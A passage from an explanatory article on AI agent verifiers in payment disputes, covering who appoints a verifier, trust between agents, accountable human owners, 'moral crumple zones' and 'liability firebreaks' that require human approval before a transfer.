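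If the platform that hosts the agents appoints the verifier and earns its fees from sellers, it has a reason to prefer a verifier that sides with them, as the firms in Gujarat had a reason to prefer lenient auditors. Having buyers and sellers appoint the verifier jointly would reduce this problem, provided both have a real say.

In an open environment, such as the public internet, no authority can impose a verifier on both sides. Reid and colleagues advise treating any unknown agent as a possible adversary, however cooperative it seems. A company can still use a verifier to decide whether to trust a claim or make a payment, but the verdict doesn't bind anyone else. To get a binding decision, the two sides would have to agree on a judge and put money in escrow before they deal with each other, in effect creating a small shared framework. The bonds that Tomašev and colleagues propose and the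 TRUST network are meant for markets like this.

### Who answers for a wrong verdict?

A verifier can't be punished or pay damages, so a person or an organisation has to be responsible for it. Reid and colleagues recommend linking each agent to a named owner who is accountable for its setup and behaviour. A verifier's owner would be responsible for the choice of model, the rules and the tests, even when someone else reviews individual cases.

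Naming a responsible person doesn't help if that person has no real control. Tomašev and colleagues use the term "moral crumple zone" for people who are put into a chain of agents mainly to take the blame. A clerk who must approve 200 verdicts a day, has no access to the bank account and can't stop a payment is in this position. Reviewers should have access to the evidence, time to read it, and the power to halt or reverse what the agents do.

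When several companies are involved, Tomašev and colleagues assign liability according to the contracts between them. Suppose a company hires an outside provider to run the verifier, and the provider hires a subcontractor to read bank references. The subcontractor misreads one, the verifier wrongly decides that an invoice is unpaid, and the company pays 48,000 euros a second time. The company claims its loss from the provider, which can't avoid liability by blaming the subcontractor but can claim from it in turn.

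Long chains make this slow and uncertain, so Tomašev and colleagues also propose "liability firebreaks". At set points in the chain, an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down or stop and ask a person for new authority. For the verifier, the natural point is just before the payment, when either the provider would have to guarantee the verdict or someone at the company would have to approve the transfer. If the provider's contract limits its liability to the fee for one verdict, the guarantee is worth very little, and the company should treat the decision to pay as its own.
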